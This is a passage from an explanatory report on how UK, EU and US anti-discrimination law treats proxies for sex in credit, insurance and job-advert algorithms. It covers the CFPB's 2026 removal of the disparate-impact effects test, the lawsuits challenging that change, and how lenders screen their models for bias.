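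In Adult, the old census dataset, "husband" and "wife" would almost certainly count as inextricably linked to sex, because a married person would be in the other category but for their sex. A perfect correlation isn't enough by itself. All 23 people in the dataset who were born in Laos are in the "Asian-Pacific Islander" category, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept Laos as a stand-in for race. The number is small, and *Jyske Finans* rules out presuming that everyone from a country shares one ethnic origin. Pregnancy does count as linked to sex, even though its correlation with gender was only 0.10 in the second section's example.

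Occupation falls on the indirect side because it does not correspond exactly to sex. If the bank approved everyone in a well-paid occupation and nobody else, it would turn down 40 men as well as 70 women, and even preschool teaching includes some men. The bank would have to justify the 30-point gap by showing that occupation predicts repayment and that no less harmful measure, such as current income, would achieve its aim as well. Showing that occupation predicts the loan officers' past approvals would not be enough, because the officers may have been biased.

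A combination of features, such as the former boys' school and the graduate's age in the second section, could still amount to direct discrimination. Nobody knows how complicated a combination UK or EU judges would accept.

It is also unclear how far a lender may use sex to make its model fairer. According to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), UK law has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected attribute, and the test is whether the attribute is the reason for worse treatment. But there is no official guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions, so a British lender can't be sure whether it may use methods like discrimination-free pricing, which use gender to fit a model and then average over it.

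### Insurance after Test-Achats

EU law once let member states exempt insurers from equal treatment if statistics showed that sex affected risk. A Belgian consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged this, and in March 2011 the Court of Justice struck down the exemption from 21 December 2012. Insurers could then no longer justify charging women and men different premiums on the grounds that sex helps to predict claims, although it does.

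European Commission guidelines from December 2011 let insurers keep using features that correlate with sex if those features are true risk factors in their own right. For example, an insurer may charge more to insure a car with a large engine even if men drive more of those cars, but it may not base car insurance prices on the driver's height or weight. The Commission's distinction resembles Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy, which depends on why a feature predicts the outcome.

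A feature can pass this test and still carry a good deal of gender into the price. In the third section's health insurance example, smoking was a true risk factor, but most of the gap between smokers and non-smokers in the gender-blind model was due to gender. The guidelines address whether an insurer may use smoking, but give no method for calculating how much weight to give it.

### Facebook job adverts and data on sex

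Two equality bodies have applied discrimination law to an algorithm that chooses who sees a job advert. The campaign group Global Witness bought job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex, and found that the platform showed some mostly to men and others mostly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated on grounds of sex. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion and classed the discrimination as indirect.

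Neither body can impose its finding as a court can, and Meta disputes the French one. But both decisions suggest that a claimant doesn't have to identify the proxy. Showing that a system designed for an apparently neutral purpose, such as getting clicks, distributed jobs unequally was enough to require Meta to explain why.

Anyone running such a check needs to know people's sex. EU data protection law places extra restrictions on "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards. Sex is not a special category, so a lender doesn't need this exception to compare women with men, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. It might need the exception to study pregnancy, which is health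 data, or to compare women from different ethnic groups.

### The change in US credit law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which usually requires intent or an explicit rule based on sex, from disparate impact, which requires neither. An unintended proxy is therefore very unlikely to count as disparate treatment, no matter how closely it tracks sex.

The Supreme Court took a narrow view of intent in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for public jobs, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court upheld the policy because the state had not adopted it in order to exclude women, even though this effect was foreseeable.

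Disparate impact was therefore the main legal protection against unintended proxies in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to it since 1977 as the "effects test". Under the official commentary, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed one group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The commentary's example was a minimum income for an overdraft, which could exclude more women than men. A lender could keep the requirement if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

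The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria are unlawful only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender that chose occupation as a criterion to turn women away would still break the law, but a lender that chose it to predict defaults would not, whatever the effect on women.

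The agency's main argument is that the Act's wording does not cover disparate impact. In a 2015 Fair Housing Act case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The housing law forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of sex or race, which describes a consequence. The credit law forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" sex, and the CFPB finds no reference to consequences there or anywhere else in the Act. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports from 1975 and 1976, one of which said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB considers these reports insufficient without support in the text.

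The CFPB also argues that the effects test could defeat the Act's purpose, because a lender afraid of liability might consider sex or race when designing its policies, or avoid a new policy that would give more people credit. It believes that pressure to balance outcomes between groups raises constitutional problems too.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and most came from individuals. Consumer groups argued that Congress had taken "on the basis of" from *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They also pointed out that the Act requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that this requirement could refer to different degrees of intent.

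The Supreme Court's 2015 decision also covered the part of the housing law that deals with home loans, which is harder for the CFPB to explain because that part, like the credit law, doesn't mention consequences. The CFPB responds that the same part has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and that the credit law has nothing like it. That distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it the CFPB concedes that a ban on discrimination can cover effects without saying so directly.

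Critics also object that intent is especially hard to prove when the weights come from a model. The CFPB responded that disparate-impact liability burdens AI developers and could hold back models that would widen access to credit. It added that, regardless, Congress sets the law's limits.

Appeals courts have not settled whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two have found that it does, and two have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. The CFPB says none of the four courts analysed the text closely. But courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could reject the CFPB's interpretation even if the new regulation survives.

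### The lawsuits and the laws that still apply

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued over the rule in May 2026 in the federal court in Washington, DC. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* summarises the complaint, which alleges that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, that the 32-day comment period was too short and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

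A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC represents them, so its account of the rule is an opponent's. Neither court had ruled by early December 2026, according to reports, and the new rule remained in force.

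For mortgages and other loans secured on a home, borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but the Supreme Court has read the Act to allow them, and the department can't change that reading.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers have to rely on state law. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, and it names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong ones. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Two women denied the same personal loan by the same model may therefore have different rights if they live in different states.

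Regulation B also keeps some specific bans that matter for women and don't depend on the effects test. A lender may not discount income because it comes from part-time work, or use statistics about how likely a category of people is to have children and so earn less.

### How lenders screen their variables

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside consultants about how US lenders check their models. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed the rule.

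Lenders' staff usually begin by checking the list of features for protected attributes and obvious proxies, and considering whether each remaining feature has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then calculate which features correlate strongly with a protected attribute. Many lenders sort the features into red, yellow and green lists. Red features are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

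This kind of screening works well for single, strong proxies. Occupation's correlation with gender in the bank's files is 0.30, so it might be rated yellow or green depending on the cut-off. A statistical check would rank pregnancy as safer than occupation, and only a person reading the list would notice the problem. Checks on single features also miss combinations of features that act as a proxy together.

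Models that approve loans or set prices usually get a second test for disparate impact. Some lenders compare approval rates or average scores between groups. One lender compares predicted defaults with each group's past default rate, and treats the model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap between groups. With data on sex, a similar comparison could detect the kind of error Coots and colleagues found, where a lender overestimated women's risk.

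Lenders often lack those data, however. They have an accepted way to estimate race from surnames and addresses, but most have no established method for other characteristics. Interviewees said their firms tested mainly for race and sex, yet Black and colleagues list sex among the attributes on which lenders often lack data.

If a model shows a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory one. Most use *drop-one analysis*, in which they remove one feature, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models, presumably because the remaining features can make up for the missing one. A few lenders instead train thousands of models with different settings and, among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best, choose the one with the smallest gap.

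Internal rules can make the search harder. Many lenders try to avoid any suspicion of disparate treatment by not letting modellers see protected attributes, or even bias test results. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender limits how often its modellers can run an automatic bias estimate, because they could work out customers' demographics by running it repeatedly.

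Executives then decide whether to accept the fairer model. Some firms accept no loss of performance, and one interviewee complained of modellers who treated a difference of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it, but won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

Interviewees said that regular inspection by regulators was the main reason for this work, more than the risk of lawsuits. If they are right, the CFPB's change could reduce testing even where housing or state law still covers disparate impact. Lenders had asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check for bias, but it declined to give guidance. The study can't show how lenders have responded since, and it included no small lenders or state regulators.

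### Caps on proxy power

Some interviewees wanted regulators to give them a number. Regulators could do that by capping *proxy power*, which is how closely a feature or set of features tracks a protected attribute. The thresholds of Datta and colleagues and of Sharma, described in the second section, could serve as caps if a regulator set them instead of the lender.

The choice of measure would matter as much as the threshold. A correlation cap of 0.2 would ban occupation from the bank's model and allow pregnancy, the opposite of what European courts would do. Sharma's test uses the most revealing value of a feature. With the 95% threshold and enough records, it would flag pregnancy, because everyone who is pregnant is a woman, and pass the bank's two occupation groups. This result is much closer to the idea of an inextricable link. However, the test would also flag the job title of preschool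 teacher, which UK courts would consider under indirect discrimination.

A cap also applies whether or not a feature is useful. Engine size might exceed it and still be a true risk factor, while a weak proxy with no bearing on repayment would be allowed. Yeom and colleagues let the user exempt justified features, but a regulator would then have to decide which features qualify, and lenders would have a reason to argue for the ones they already use. Huang and Hooker's approach avoids some of this by limiting how much a feature's coefficient may change when the protected attribute is added to the model. This targets the part of the weight that comes from gender, but it requires data on both gender and outcomes.

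### A model that penalises career gaps

Suppose a lender's model gives so much weight to career gaps that it rejects everyone who has had one and approves everyone else. As in the sixth section's example, two-thirds of women and one-third of men have had a gap, so the model approves a third of the women and two-thirds of the men. Nobody at the lender intended this difference. The model gives gaps that weight because people with gaps defaulted more often in the training data.

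In the UK, this is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because the feature applies to both sexes and the model also rejects a third of the men. That is so even if a particular woman would not have taken her break but for being a woman, since some of the other rejected women would have taken one as men too. The answer would change if the lender recorded maternity leave as a separate kind of gap and the model penalised it. Everyone who lost out through that feature would be a woman, and lack of intent would be no defence.

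A lender's use of ordinary career gaps would support a claim of indirect discrimination in the UK or the EU. The lender would need to show that gaps predict default among people with the same current income and debts, and that no alternative, such as counting only recent gaps, would work nearly as well. It should also check how much the weight on gaps shrinks when it adds gender to the model. If the weight shrinks a lot, gaps are serving partly as a proxy for gender, and that part of the weight would be hard to justify.

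In the US, the result depends on the type of decision:

| Decision | Claim available without proof of intent | What the defendant would have to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loan, on the CFPB's reading | None under federal credit law | Nothing |
| Personal loan in a state whose law covers effects | Disparate impact under state law | Usually a business need for the rule |
| Mortgage | Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | A business need; the claimant can point to a less discriminatory alternative |
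| Hiring | Disparate impact under employment law | That the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business |

A rejected applicant for a personal loan could still ask a court to disagree with the CFPB. She could also look for evidence of intent, such as an email recommending that the model use career gaps to avoid lending to mothers. Evidence that the lender learned of the disparity between women and men and kept the model anyway would probably not be enough if the court took the same view of intent as in *Feeney*. Regulation B's ban on using statistics about childbearing comes close to covering this case, but it concerns predictions about a category of people, whereas a past career gap is a fact about the applicant.

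Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives the example of a promotion algorithm that ignores sex but penalises employees who take more paternity leave, which is a proxy for being male. Employees can ask colleagues how they were treated, but borrowers usually can't ask other applicants. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, so a woman who is refused may learn that her career gap counted against her. The notice won't show how many other women the model rejected for the same reason, and if the lender never recorded applicants' sex, it may not know either.
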